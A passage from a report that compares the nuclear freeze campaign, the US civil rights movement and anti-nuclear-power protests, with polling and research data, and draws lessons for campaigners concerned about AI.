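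Forsberg and a colleague drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then "Middle America", before taking the issue into elections.

Randall Kehler began collecting signatures for a freeze in western Massachusetts in January 1980, before the "Call" appeared, after reading about a similar proposal in the Senate. He and other activists gathered more than 12,000, enough to put a freeze on the November ballot in three state senate districts. National leaders were dismayed, because an early defeat could have ended the idea. But the freeze won by 59% to 41% and carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military buildup, won the presidency the same day. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Reagan carried 33 of the 62 towns, and the freeze passed in 30 of those 33.

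Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reported in March 1982 that the "Call" had drawn little attention before November 1980, so that month is the best date for the takeoff. In December 1980, a California couple, Jo and Nick Seidita, started a campaign for a statewide ballot after reading about the Massachusetts vote in a magazine. By the following August, 84 groups had joined it. In March 1982, Time counted freeze resolutions from 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures. That month, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils had endorsed the freeze, about twelve times Time's count twenty months earlier, a doubling time of between five and six months.

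The freeze proposal was popular from the start. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," Forsberg told Time. In a Gallup poll of June 1981, when the campaign was still small, 72% of Americans said they would favor a US-Soviet agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Six polls in 1982 and five in 1983 had almost identical averages, with 72% in favor and 20% against in 1983. Support for the freeze therefore hardly changed while the movement grew from a few peace groups to millions of people. The campaign had little need to persuade people, and mainly gave the majority who already agreed a way to act.

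The proposal's simplicity mattered because arms control had become a subject for specialists, and voters who could not follow a treaty on launchers and warheads could still understand a call to stop. The proposal also kept very different people together, since pacifists could see it as a first step toward abolishing nuclear weapons and moderates as a way to keep the existing balance.

Local votes then spread the campaign. A town meeting already had a date, a hall and an audience, so activists did not have to persuade people to travel to a protest, just as Earth Day's organizers had found their audiences in school. Each vote also gave local newspapers a result to report and the next town an example to copy. Voters gave up nothing by supporting the campaign, since Vermont had no missiles and no town could bind the president.

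The Reagan administration made people afraid of nuclear war. In October 1981 Reagan said that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe, and other officials talked about prevailing in one. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 had already made people uneasy about anything nuclear. *The SDI* (Santese 2023) reports that in June 1981, 47% of Americans thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was likely within ten years.

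### A march and ten statewide votes

On June 12, 1982, demonstrators filled Central Park in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. Wittner and Maar put the crowd at nearly a million, while other accounts give about 700,000. By either count, it was probably the largest political demonstration the country had seen. The largest known earlier American protest against nuclear weapons, the women's protest of 1961, drew 50,000 people across sixty cities. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

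That autumn, places with about a third of the American electorate voted on a nuclear freeze. The political scientist Austin Ranney tallied the statewide results in an article that a White House aide passed to a colleague. The article is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)* folder. Turnout here is the share of the voting-age population that voted on the question.

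| | In favor | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 76% | 24% |
| Massachusetts | 74% | 41% |
| District of Columbia | 70% | 23% |
| New Jersey | 66% | 34% |
| Oregon | 62% | 50% |
| Rhode Island | 59% | 38% |
| North Dakota | 58% | 50% |
| Michigan | 57% | 43% |
| California | 52% | 40% |
| Arizona | 41% | 33% |

These votes add up to about 9.9 million for the freeze and 7.0 million against. Wittner counts victories in nine of ten states, while Ranney counts eight of nine plus the District of Columbia. The difference appears to be Montana, which voted against hosting the new MX missile. The freeze also won in 34 of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it.

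The results were impressive, but they also suggest that few people voted mainly on this issue. Ranney found that turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6%, against 40.2% for all the referendums he studied that year, although some observers had predicted exceptional interest. Without Wisconsin, which voted in September, the freeze average rises to 39.1%, close to the overall figure. California, the largest state to vote on the freeze, passed it by four points and on the same day elected a senator, Pete Wilson, who had opposed it.

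The California campaign won its vote without making the movement much stronger. It spent about $2 million on advertisements, including one in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon play poker with matches on a floor covered in gasoline. A local activist complained that the money had not built a network that could produce a hundred letters at a moment's notice.

### Congress and the White House

Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February 1982, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced one in the Senate on March 10. The text was softer than the "Call". It called on the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze and would not have bound the president. The White House still lobbied hard against it, and the House rejected the freeze by 204 to 202 on August 5.

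Democrats gained House seats in the November 1982 elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. A week later Congress authorized money for the MX missile. Members could vote for both, which let them please voters who wanted a freeze without stopping any weapons. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a separate freeze resolution that autumn.

Reagan's staff had taken the movement seriously since the spring of 1982. Wittner quotes David Gergen, the communications director, as later recalling that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans. Robert McFarlane, then a senior security official, led a group from several departments that worked against it. In a memo of April 16, another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the movement would be exceedingly difficult to neutralize and advised against deriding people who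 supported the freeze for moral reasons. The next day Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

On May 9, sixteen months after taking office, Reagan proposed new talks on reducing long-range weapons. His administration also kept attacking the freeze campaign. In November, he claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start it, but an FBI report made public in March 1983 found no evidence that the Soviets controlled the campaign.

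On March 23, 1983, one week after the House opened its debate on a nuclear freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a shield against missiles. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be a "uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Opponents, who called the program Star Wars, found it hard to organize against something that existed only as research.

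The nuclear freeze campaign gained political influence quickly. Seventeen months after the vote in western Massachusetts, President Reagan had changed how he talked about nuclear war. But the campaign had won no binding law or treaty by 1984, whereas the earlier wave ended with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

| | Test ban | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| First organized warning | 1956 | April 1980 |
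| Takeoff | November 1957 | November 1980 |
| Peak mobilization | November 1961 | June 12, 1982 |
| First binding law or treaty | September 1963 | None before the movement faded; December 1987 at the earliest |

Popularity does not explain why the test ban succeeded and the freeze failed. Graham concluded, from four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980, that public support of 60 to 69% usually influences policy even against powerful opponents in government, and that 70 to 79% practically compels the government to act. The test ban fits that rule, but the freeze, which had 72% support, does not. Reagan, a popular president, could refuse the freeze because most of its supporters did not make it a condition of their vote. He won 49 states in 1984, when the Democratic platform included the freeze.

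### Larger crowds in the Netherlands

The Dutch protests were much larger relative to the country's population. In December 1979 the NATO allies agreed to station new American missiles in Western Europe, including 48 in the Netherlands. About 400,000 people marched against them in Amsterdam in November 1981, and about 550,000 in The Hague in October 1983. The march in The Hague drew nearly 4% of the Dutch population, while a million people in New York would have been less than 0.5% of Americans. Klandermans and Oegema studied the march in The Hague to learn why sympathizers stay home.

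Dutch churches had been organizing against nuclear weapons since 1977, and they asked their own country to act first, the kind of one-sided step that Americans had opposed in polls. Dutch governments postponed the decision several times and accepted the missiles only in November 1985. The missiles never arrived, because the superpowers agreed to abolish the whole class two years later. The Dutch campaign had won a delay long enough to keep the missiles out, which a small country's parliament could grant. Congress could not grant the American campaign a freeze in the same way, because a freeze also needed the Soviet Union's agreement.

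### What did the freeze achieve?

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the production, testing and deployment of one class of weapon, which was part of what Forsberg had asked for. Historians disagree about whether the freeze campaign deserves credit for the treaty. If it does, the campaign produced a binding result about seven years after it took off.

Wittner argues that the movement changed Reagan's course. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. By the autumn of 1983 he was telling his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Wittner also thinks the movement influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and often met Western peace campaigners. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the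 demands of antiwar organizations, among others.

Other historians credit Reagan himself. Maar, who sides with the movement, describes a group of recent books that portray Reagan as a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons whose convictions led to the treaties. Nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983. After an early screening, Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The entry supports the view that he was sincere, but it does little to separate the two explanations, because the film was itself part of the public concern that the freeze campaign had helped to create.

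The strongest reason to doubt the movement's influence is the Soviet role in the treaty. Reagan reached no arms agreement with Gorbachev's predecessors, even when the freeze campaign was at its height. The treaty came long after the marches had ended, when Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wanted a deal. His tribute to the peace movement is weak evidence because he was courting Western opinion.

Officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, so their memoirs are a poor guide to such disputes. Meyer suggests looking instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. The changes of 1982 meet this test well. Reagan's new language came five weeks after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution and one day after Cavaney's memo, and Santese found that officials planned the May proposal partly to regain control of the debate. Gergen and McFarlane also admitted that they worried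 about losing votes for new weapons, though they mostly kept those votes.

Protest probably helped to produce the offer that led to the treaty of 1987. In November 1981, three days before the Amsterdam march, Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Santese writes that the administration knew the Soviets would refuse and wanted to look like the peacemaker, mainly to European audiences. The treaty also required a change of leadership in Moscow. Gorbachev accepted much the same bargain six years after Reagan offered it.

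### Why both waves faded

The test-ban movement collapsed within months of its success. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it closed down. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. He cites a different source for each figure, so the two may not be quite comparable, but the magazines, films and novels of the time show the same fall in interest.

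Boyer gives several reasons for the decline. The treaty made the danger seem smaller, and testing had moved underground, so it no longer put fallout in milk. Officials promoted cheap nuclear power, and strategists promised that deterrence would work indefinitely. Activists then turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Disarmament was ninth on the agenda of SANE's board in July 1966, and in 1969 the organization dropped "Nuclear" from its name. But the war came too late to explain how the decline began. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was already remarking on the public's changed mood in January 1964, more than a year before the war's big escalation.

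Meyer thinks that such waves of protest rise and fall with what governments do. Mass campaigns form when experts and politicians who usually have influence inside government start losing the argument there and turn to the public for help. They fade once officials appear to be managing the problem again, even if little has changed, because marching then seems less urgent. In his view, campaigners' influence therefore often weakens their own movement, since each concession makes it harder to get people to the next march. He rejects explanations based on fatigue, including Downs's idea that the public loses interest in a regular cycle.

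The record fits Meyer's argument rather well. In 1963 a treaty that let testing continue was enough to make most supporters leave the movement. In 1983 Reagan's arms talks and his proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, offered people another answer to the same fear, though they don't seem to have changed many minds about the freeze. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 but kept asking about the Initiative. The movement was also hurt when newspapers and television lost interest after 1983, and when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made an agreement with Moscow look less attractive.

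Maar quotes the British historian E.P. Thompson, a leader of the European protests, as saying that most social movements last about six years and have little effect if they make no impact in that time. SANE's first advertisement appeared just under six years before the treaty, and the freeze campaign's first ballot came about four years before Reagan's re-election. What remained of the freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

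## The American civil rights movement, 1954 to 1965

The civil rights movement won two landmark laws despite public disapproval of its protests. When Gallup asked in 1961, 1963 and 1964 whether demonstrations were helping or hurting the cause, a majority said each time that they were hurting it. That majority was largest in May 1964, five weeks before President Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act. The nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, won no law although nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted a freeze.

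### Fifty years of groundwork

The movement's first organized warning came in 1909, when Black and white reformers founded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). By then, Southern states had taken the vote from nearly all their Black citizens and required separate schools, trains and restaurants. The NAACP fought mostly in court. In May 1954 its lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools violated the Constitution.

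The ruling changed little at first. Its main effect was to provoke massive resistance from white Southerners (Andrews and Biggs, *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, 2006). Alabama outlawed the NAACP.

In December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Black residents stayed off the buses for a year, until a Supreme Court ruling against segregated seating took effect. Their leaders had never heard of a bus boycott in Baton Rouge two years earlier, which suggests that news of Black protest did not travel far at the time. The Montgomery boycott made a young minister, Martin Luther King, famous, and led to the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), a network of activist ministers. But the SCLC's drive to register voters floundered. In 1958 Ella Baker, who ran the drive, feared that "we are losing the initiative".

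At the end of the 1950s, the movement had lawyers, churches and colleges but little momentum. The NAACP had branches in 206 of the 334 Southern cities that Andrews and Biggs studied. Black colleges had 35% more students than at the start of the decade. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a small group that specialized in nonviolent direct action, was beginning to open chapters in the South.

Activists had even tried the sit-in, the tactic that would soon transform the movement. CORE members sat in at a Chicago restaurant in 1943. In 1958, young NAACP members in Wichita and four Oklahoma cities occupied lunch counters for months and forced several to serve Black customers, but those protests did not spread further.

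### From one lunch counter to 66 cities

On February 1, 1960, four first-year students at a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. More students joined them over the following days. A week later students elsewhere in the state began to copy them, and by April 14 sit-ins had taken place in 66 cities. The number of cities had doubled every twelve days on average. Tens of thousands of people took part, which makes February 1960 the movement's takeoff.

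Sociologists long argued about whether the sit-ins were spontaneous or the work of churches and civil rights groups. Most had studied only cities that had sit-ins, so they could not tell how those cities differed from the rest. Andrews and Biggs studied every Southern city with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 Black residents, including the 268 that had no sit-ins.

They followed each city day by day, leaving out Sundays, until its first sit-in or until April 14. This gave them 18,990 "city-days". They then estimated *p*, the chance that a city with no sit-in so far would have its first one that day, with an equation of this form:

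ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (traits of the city) + *c* × (earlier sit-ins elsewhere)

The traits included the number of Black college students, the presence of civil rights groups, and how repressive the state was. Earlier sit-ins counted for more if they were recent and nearby. To test the effect of news, Andrews and Biggs checked whether a newspaper from a city with a new sit-in reached more than 5% of households in another city's county. Personal ties were harder to measure, so they checked instead whether colleges in the two cities played each other at sports.

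A typical city had an NAACP branch, no other civil rights group and 16 Black college students. The table shows how each difference, taken alone, would have changed that city's daily chance of a first sit-in.

| Difference from the typical city | Daily chance of a first sit-in |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22% |
| 425 Black college students | 1.97% |
| Students sit in at a city 10 miles away | 0.82% |
| A CORE chapter | 0.64% |
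| An NAACP college chapter | 0.48% |
| An SCLC affiliate | 0.43% (not statistically significant) |
| Students sit in at a city 100 miles away | 0.29% |

News coverage helped the sit-ins spread. The typical city was roughly three times as likely to have a sit-in if a newspaper from a city with a new one circulated there, even when the two cities were 250 miles apart. Lonnie King, a student in Atlanta, read about the Greensboro sit-in in a Black newspaper and took the article to his fellow student Julian Bond, and the two went on to lead the sit-ins in Atlanta. The newspaper opposed the tactic, but its coverage still helped spread the protests by letting readers know they were happening.

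Personal ties between cities had no detectable effect on the spread of sit-ins. Andrews and Biggs used sports fixtures to measure these ties, which is a crude measure of friendship, but they also searched contemporary accounts and later interviews and found nobody who had heard of a sit-in from an acquaintance in another city. Students did recruit their friends within a campus once a few of them had seen the news.

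Existing organizations also helped sit-ins start, even when they were small. The NAACP was by far the strongest civil rights group, but the number of members it had in a city made no discernible difference. CORE's income in 1959 was 7% of the NAACP's, yet a CORE chapter almost tripled a city's chances of a sit-in. The CORE chapter that started the Tallahassee sit-ins had 18 dues-paying members. In Nashville, a handful of students had attended workshops on nonviolence since the autumn. One of them, John Lewis, recalled that 90 to 95% of the people who came to the church the week before the first sit-in had no training. It is uncertain which group helped most, because only 12 of the 334 cities had a CORE chapter and the differences between CORE, the SCLC and the NAACP's college chapters could be due to chance.

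The study helps answer whether movements need long groundwork or a sudden trigger. Groundwork explains much of where the sit-ins happened. On the morning of February 1, 1960, Greensboro had the third-highest estimated chance of a sit-in among all 334 cities, and first-placed Tallahassee's chance was about two thousand times that of the median city. The wave could have started in Tallahassee, but it was unlikely to start in a typical city. Groundwork explains the timing much less well. Andrews and Biggs reran a model that predicts the yearly number of Black protests from grievances, NAACP membership and political conditions. It predicted slightly more protest in the late 1950s than earlier in the decade, but nothing like the surge of 1960.

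In May 1960, Nashville became the first major city to give in to the protests. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015), a later study of the same 334 cities, found that businesses tended to desegregate where opposition was weak, where political conditions were favorable, and where Black residents had economic leverage.

### Birmingham, Washington and Selma

In the spring of 1963 King's SCLC and local activists campaigned against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Police turned dogs and fire hoses on young demonstrators in front of television cameras, and protests spread across the South. Andrews and Gaby cite an estimate of 758 demonstrations and more than 13,000 arrests in ten weeks. On June 11, President John F. Kennedy went on television to call for a civil rights law. On August 28, more than 200,000 people joined the March on Washington. Kennedy was assassinated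 before the bill passed, and Johnson signed it on July 2, 1964. It banned segregation in restaurants, hotels and other public places, and discrimination in employment.

The movement's leaders had chosen Birmingham partly for its police chief's temper, and two years later they chose Selma, Alabama, for the same reason. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020), a study of Black protest in the 1960s, describes how carefully they planned for television. They often demonstrated in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and Selma was close to television stations in Montgomery. On March 7, 1965, state troopers and sheriff's deputies beat marchers on a bridge in Selma. Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act on August 6.

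| Campaign | Began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery bus boycott | December 1955 | Integrated buses in Montgomery | One year |
| Sit-ins | February 1960 | Integrated lunch counters in Nashville | Three months |
| Birmingham | April 1963 | Civil Rights Act | Fifteen months |
| Selma march | March 1965 | Voting Rights Act | Five months |

The federal law came five months after the march, which is very fast, but activists had been working in Selma long before the cameras arrived. The Civil Rights Movement Archive lists a "Freedom Day" there in October 1963, seventeen months before the march.

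The four dates for the whole movement are:

- First organized warning: 1909.
- Takeoff: February 1, 1960.
- Peak mobilization: August 28, 1963.
- First binding law: July 2, 1964.

By this count, the movement took 51 years to take off and another four years and five months to win a strong law. Congress had already passed civil rights acts in 1957 and 1960, but they were weak and dealt mainly with voting. On a strict reading, the 1957 act would put the movement's first legislative win before its takeoff, much as the pollution laws of the early 1960s do for environmentalism.

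### Civil rights on Gallup's question

Public concern about civil rights had already risen quickly in 1957, when President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a white high school. The share of Americans naming race as the country's most important problem jumped to 27%, according to Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem*, but soon fell back.

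Gallup did not ask the question every month in the 1960s. The first two figures below come from polls that Wasow analyzed. The third is from Gallup's article, the fourth is from Lyons's *Gallup Brain*, and the fifth is from Kohut's *Despite mixed views on civil rights in 1965, Americans largely supported Selma* (2015). The last is from the Nixon Foundation (2008), which was correcting a historian's claim about the politics of 1966.

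| Date | Named civil rights or race | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | About 5% | |
| Mid-1963 | 48% | Birmingham |
| September 1963 | 52% | March on Washington |
| July 23–28, 1964 | 60% | Civil Rights Act; riot in Harlem |
| February 1965 | 26% | |
| May 1966 | 9% | |

The share of Americans naming civil rights doubled about every two months between December 1962 and the middle of 1963, while mentions of the environment after 1968 took about seven months to double. Civil rights then stayed prominent for a year. A quarter or more of Americans named it in several Gallup surveys between September 1963 and September 1964, and more than 40% did at several points around the time the Civil Rights Act passed. Only 6% named pollution in the year of the Clean Air Act.

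One Gallup article says the share of people naming race as the top problem peaked at 52% in September 1963, but Lyons, also writing for Gallup, reports 60% for July 1964. The two may have grouped the answers differently. Both figures also include people with opposite views. A Black Southerner who wanted to vote, a segregationist who feared integration and a New Yorker alarmed by the Harlem riot could all have given that answer.

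### Unpopular protests and a popular law

Most people who had heard of the movement's best-known protests disliked them. In 1961 Black and white volunteers known as Freedom Riders rode interstate buses through the South to challenge segregation, and mobs attacked several of the buses. In a Gallup poll that spring, 61% of the Americans who could say something about the riders disapproved of what they were doing and 22% approved, according to the Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*. In August 1963, 60% of those who had heard of the coming March on Washington viewed it unfavorably and 23% favorably. The Los Angeles Times' *March on Washington* (2013) gives these figures as 63% and 22%.

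Gallup asked these questions only of people who knew of the protests, about two-thirds of the public in 1961 and 71% in 1963. Opponents therefore made up a little over 40% of all adults in both years, and supporters about 15%. The unfavorable answers in 1963 include the 18% who said the march wouldn't accomplish anything, some of whom may have sympathized with it.

Pollsters asked all respondents whether protest helped or hurt. The 1961 question was about sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations, and the next two were about mass demonstrations. Louis Harris asked the last one.

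| | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1961 | 28% | 57% |
| June 1963 | 27% | 60% |
| May 1964 | 16% | 74% |
| July 1965 | 36% | 45% |

More Americans also came to think Kennedy was pushing integration too fast as the issue became more salient. Kohut (2013) reports that the share was 36% in June 1963, 41% in July and 50% after the March on Washington.

But the Civil Rights Act itself was popular. In October 1964, 58% approved of it and 31% disapproved. That same month, 73% told Gallup that Black Americans should stop demonstrating now that they had made their point. If the two results are comparable, at least 31% of Americans both approved of the law and wanted to end the kind of protest that had helped produce it. In April 1965, 76% favored a voting rights law.

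Selma was an exception to the public's hostility toward protesters. In May 1965, Harris asked people whether they sided more with the civil rights groups or with the State of Alabama, and 48% chose the civil rights groups and 21% Alabama. The question asked people to choose between two sides after television had shown Alabama state troopers beating marchers. But in March, 56% disapproved of clergymen from their own church joining civil rights marches.

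The movement gained political force by causing disruption and making race a leading public concern. It did not need most Americans to approve of the protesters. Sit-ins and boycotts cost businesses money, mass arrests filled jails, and pictures of police violence embarrassed the federal government. Once half the country saw race as the nation's biggest problem, politicians could no longer ignore it, and the movement could offer them a specific law that most voters would accept. The nuclear freeze campaign had majority approval but did not cause this kind of disruption, so Reagan could wait it out.

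Kennedy's death and Johnson's skill with Congress also helped pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but they cannot explain why Kennedy proposed it. He first asked for a law of this scope in the weeks after the Birmingham protests, almost two and a half years into his presidency. This is among the clearest cases of a movement's influence by Meyer's test, which looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests.

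### Wasow's study of protest and votes

Omar Wasow, then a political scientist at Princeton, studied whether Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 changed news coverage, public opinion and votes, and whether the effects differed when the protesters themselves used violence. He combined records of protests with 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, about 400,000 pages of congressional debate, polls on what Americans saw as the country's most important problem, and county election results.

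Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest held in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties farther away. He tracked each county's change across the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which removes any fixed difference between counties. He used the Democratic share of the vote as a rough measure of support for Black interests, because Democrats had become the party of civil rights. In counties at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

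Counties near riots may have been turning against the Democrats for other reasons, so Wasow used rain, which affected rioting but not politics, to isolate the effect of the violence. After a gunman killed King on April 4, 1968, protests turned violent in 137 places, while rain kept people indoors in others. Wasow used rainfall in the following week to predict which counties would be near violence, then compared the predictions with the vote that November. With this method, known as an instrumental variable, he estimated that the violence lost Democrats 5.6 to 7.9 points. As a check, he repeated the test with rain from the days before the assassination and from later in April, when few people rioted, and found no effect.

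He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without that April's violence. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who narrowly lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

Wasow attributes the difference to news coverage. When protesters were nonviolent, reporters wrote about rights, even if police attacked the protesters, and police violence brought more coverage. When protesters used violence, reporters wrote about riots and disorder, whether or not the police had also been violent. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles on nonviolent protests as in articles on violent ones, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles on violent protests. Nonviolent protest also predicted front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights the next day, and public concern a month later. Violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about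 riots, but Wasow could not show that it predicted public opinion.

There is good evidence that violence lost votes, but the size of the loss is uncertain. When Wasow compared counties without using rainfall, he put the loss from the April 1968 violence at only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall method also provides far fewer independent comparisons than there are counties, because a single storm soaks hundreds of neighboring counties. In the simulation, King lives but nothing else about the campaign changes.

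The evidence that nonviolent protest won votes is weaker. Wasow could not use the rainfall test for it, because his records contain only 18 nonviolent Black-led protests in the four weeks after the assassination. The finding rests instead on comparing similar counties, and organizers may have chosen places where opinion was already shifting in their favor.

Other researchers have found that violence sometimes helped. Wasow cites work linking riots to higher welfare spending. He also cites a study by the political scientist Ryan Enos and colleagues, which found that voters became more liberal on some education measures after a riot in Los Angeles. Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against drawing simple lessons from Wasow's results, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and happened when racial tension was near its peak. Wasow expects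 his model to fit egalitarian movements better than conservative ones. He cites experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for a movement, though evidence from recent campaigns is mixed.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Black Southerners suffered an injustice every day, and the remedy was clear. A café owner, for example, could meet a protester's demand by serving lunch. The gravest fears about AI concern harms that have not happened yet, and even people who share those fears disagree about the remedy. Some AI harms are already here, such as job losses and fraud, but the victims are scattered and may not know what they have in common.

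Segregation also gave its victims an inescapable shared identity. Andrews and Biggs think this made the sit-ins spread unusually easily, because a student in Atlanta could see the four in Greensboro as people like himself. In April 1963, 72% of Black Americans told the National Opinion Research Center that they would join a peaceful march for equal rights in their own area, though the sample was small, probably fewer than 200 people. Yet by 1969 only 19% of Black adults said that they or a family member had marched. If so many people in such a united community stayed home, turnout should be far lower in a movement of strangers who share only a worry about AI.

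The movement also had Black churches and colleges, which gave it meeting places, leaders and thousands of young people whom no white employer could fire. The Constitution already promised Black citizens equal protection and the vote, so the movement could ask courts and Congress to enforce existing rights. Campaigners on AI have no institutions as closely tied to their cause and no comparable constitutional promise to invoke.

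The finding about small groups is more likely to carry over. Eighteen people in Tallahassee were able to start a campaign because they were ready when the news arrived, so a movement with little time may gain more from training a few dozen activists in each of many cities than from signing up a large membership. Those activists would still need reporters' attention. Wasow recounts that one journalist found a peaceful demonstration in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, a dull story because there was no blood, even though the picket line was unprecedented.

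## Opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops wanted to stop technologies that companies were already selling and governments were already promoting. Campaigners on AI are in the same position, which makes these two cases the closest to theirs in that respect. The campaigns moved at very different speeds. In Germany, 27 years passed between the first big occupation of a reactor site and a law closing every reactor. European campaigners halted approvals of new GM crops about three years after the first shipments arrived. In the United States, farmers planted the same crops on tens of millions of hectares, and few people objected.

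### Reactor sites at Wyhl and Seabrook

On February 18, 1975, about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, occupied a site outside Wyhl, a village in southwestern West Germany, where builders had just started work on a reactor. Within an hour they had stopped every machine. Police removed them two days later, but on February 23 nearly 30,000 people reoccupied the site. The utility and the local authorities eventually postponed construction indefinitely, as openDemocracy recounts, and the plant was never built.

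The occupation surprised many observers, but protesters had been practicing for four years, according to a 2013 article by the historian Stephen Milder for the Environment & Society Portal. They had marched against a reactor at Fessenheim, across the Rhine in France, in 1971, and against another at Breisach in 1972. In December 1973 activists held a week-long trial occupation in Switzerland. In September 1974 they began occupying the site of a lead-processing plant in France. By then they were already threatening to occupy Wyhl too.

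Many of the occupiers were conservatives who feared for their vines and resented high-handed officials. They did not need an opinion about nuclear energy in general. In October 1978, Americans favored building more nuclear plants by two to one but opposed having one in their own community by 56% to 35%, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. A building site can therefore bring in people whom a national campaign would not reach. It also gives them something to block, because the place and start date of construction are known and delay costs the builder money. Opponents of AI data centers have the same advantage.

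People from across western Europe visited Wyhl and went home determined to repeat the protest, but most failed. They had not spent years building alliances, and the police were now better prepared. Attempted occupations at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, turned into pitched battles. Schreurs (2014), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, notes that protesters failed to stop the Brokdorf plant but later succeeded at Wackersdorf in Bavaria.

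Wyhl also inspired campaigners in New England. Opponents of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, had already tried regulators, the courts and a vote at a town meeting. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction in July 1976, they formed the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of antinuclear groups, and began occupying the site. Police arrested 18 people on August 1, 180 on August 22, and 1,414 on April 30, 1977, by The Harvard Crimson's count. Many of those arrested in April refused to post bail, so the state had to pay to hold them in National Guard armories.

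In June 1978 the Alliance accepted the governor's offer of a legal three-day rally, and about 20,000 people came, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*. The first protest had drawn 200 to 600 people, so turnout had doubled roughly every four months.

The Seabrook plant opened anyway, in 1990. Its builders had cancelled one of the two planned reactors. They finished the other in 1986, but it stood idle for more than three years, partly because the governor of neighboring Massachusetts refused to submit an evacuation plan. The delay added to the cost of the project, which reached almost seven times the original estimate, and the plant's main owner went bankrupt. The Global Nonviolent Action Database credits the campaign with deterring other companies from building reactors. That probably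 overstates the campaign's effect, because utilities nationwide were cancelling reactors as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

By then, opponents of nuclear power had won a binding law in California. In June 1976, the state's voters rejected an initiative to restrict nuclear plants after the industry spent millions of dollars campaigning against it. But the initiative had drawn attention to safety, and so had three General Electric engineers who resigned that year and said reactors were dangerous. The legislature banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

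### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Eleven days later, 30,000 people marched in San Francisco. More than 200 organizations then organized a march on Washington in less than three weeks, according to The Michigan Daily's *Carter backs nukes for now* (1979). They expected 25,000 people, but estimates of the crowd ran from 70,000 to 150,000, though the White House Historical Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* gives 65,000. In September, nearly 200,000 people attended a rally in New York, the largest of about a dozen around the country that day, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Ultimate70s' *Sunday September 23, 1979* (1979).

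| Date | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 1976 | Seabrook | 200–600 |
| April 30, 1977 | Seabrook | More than 2,000 |
| June 1978 | Seabrook | About 20,000 |
| April 8, 1979 | San Francisco | 30,000 |
| May 6, 1979 | Washington | 65,000–150,000 |
| September 23, 1979 | New York | Nearly 200,000 |
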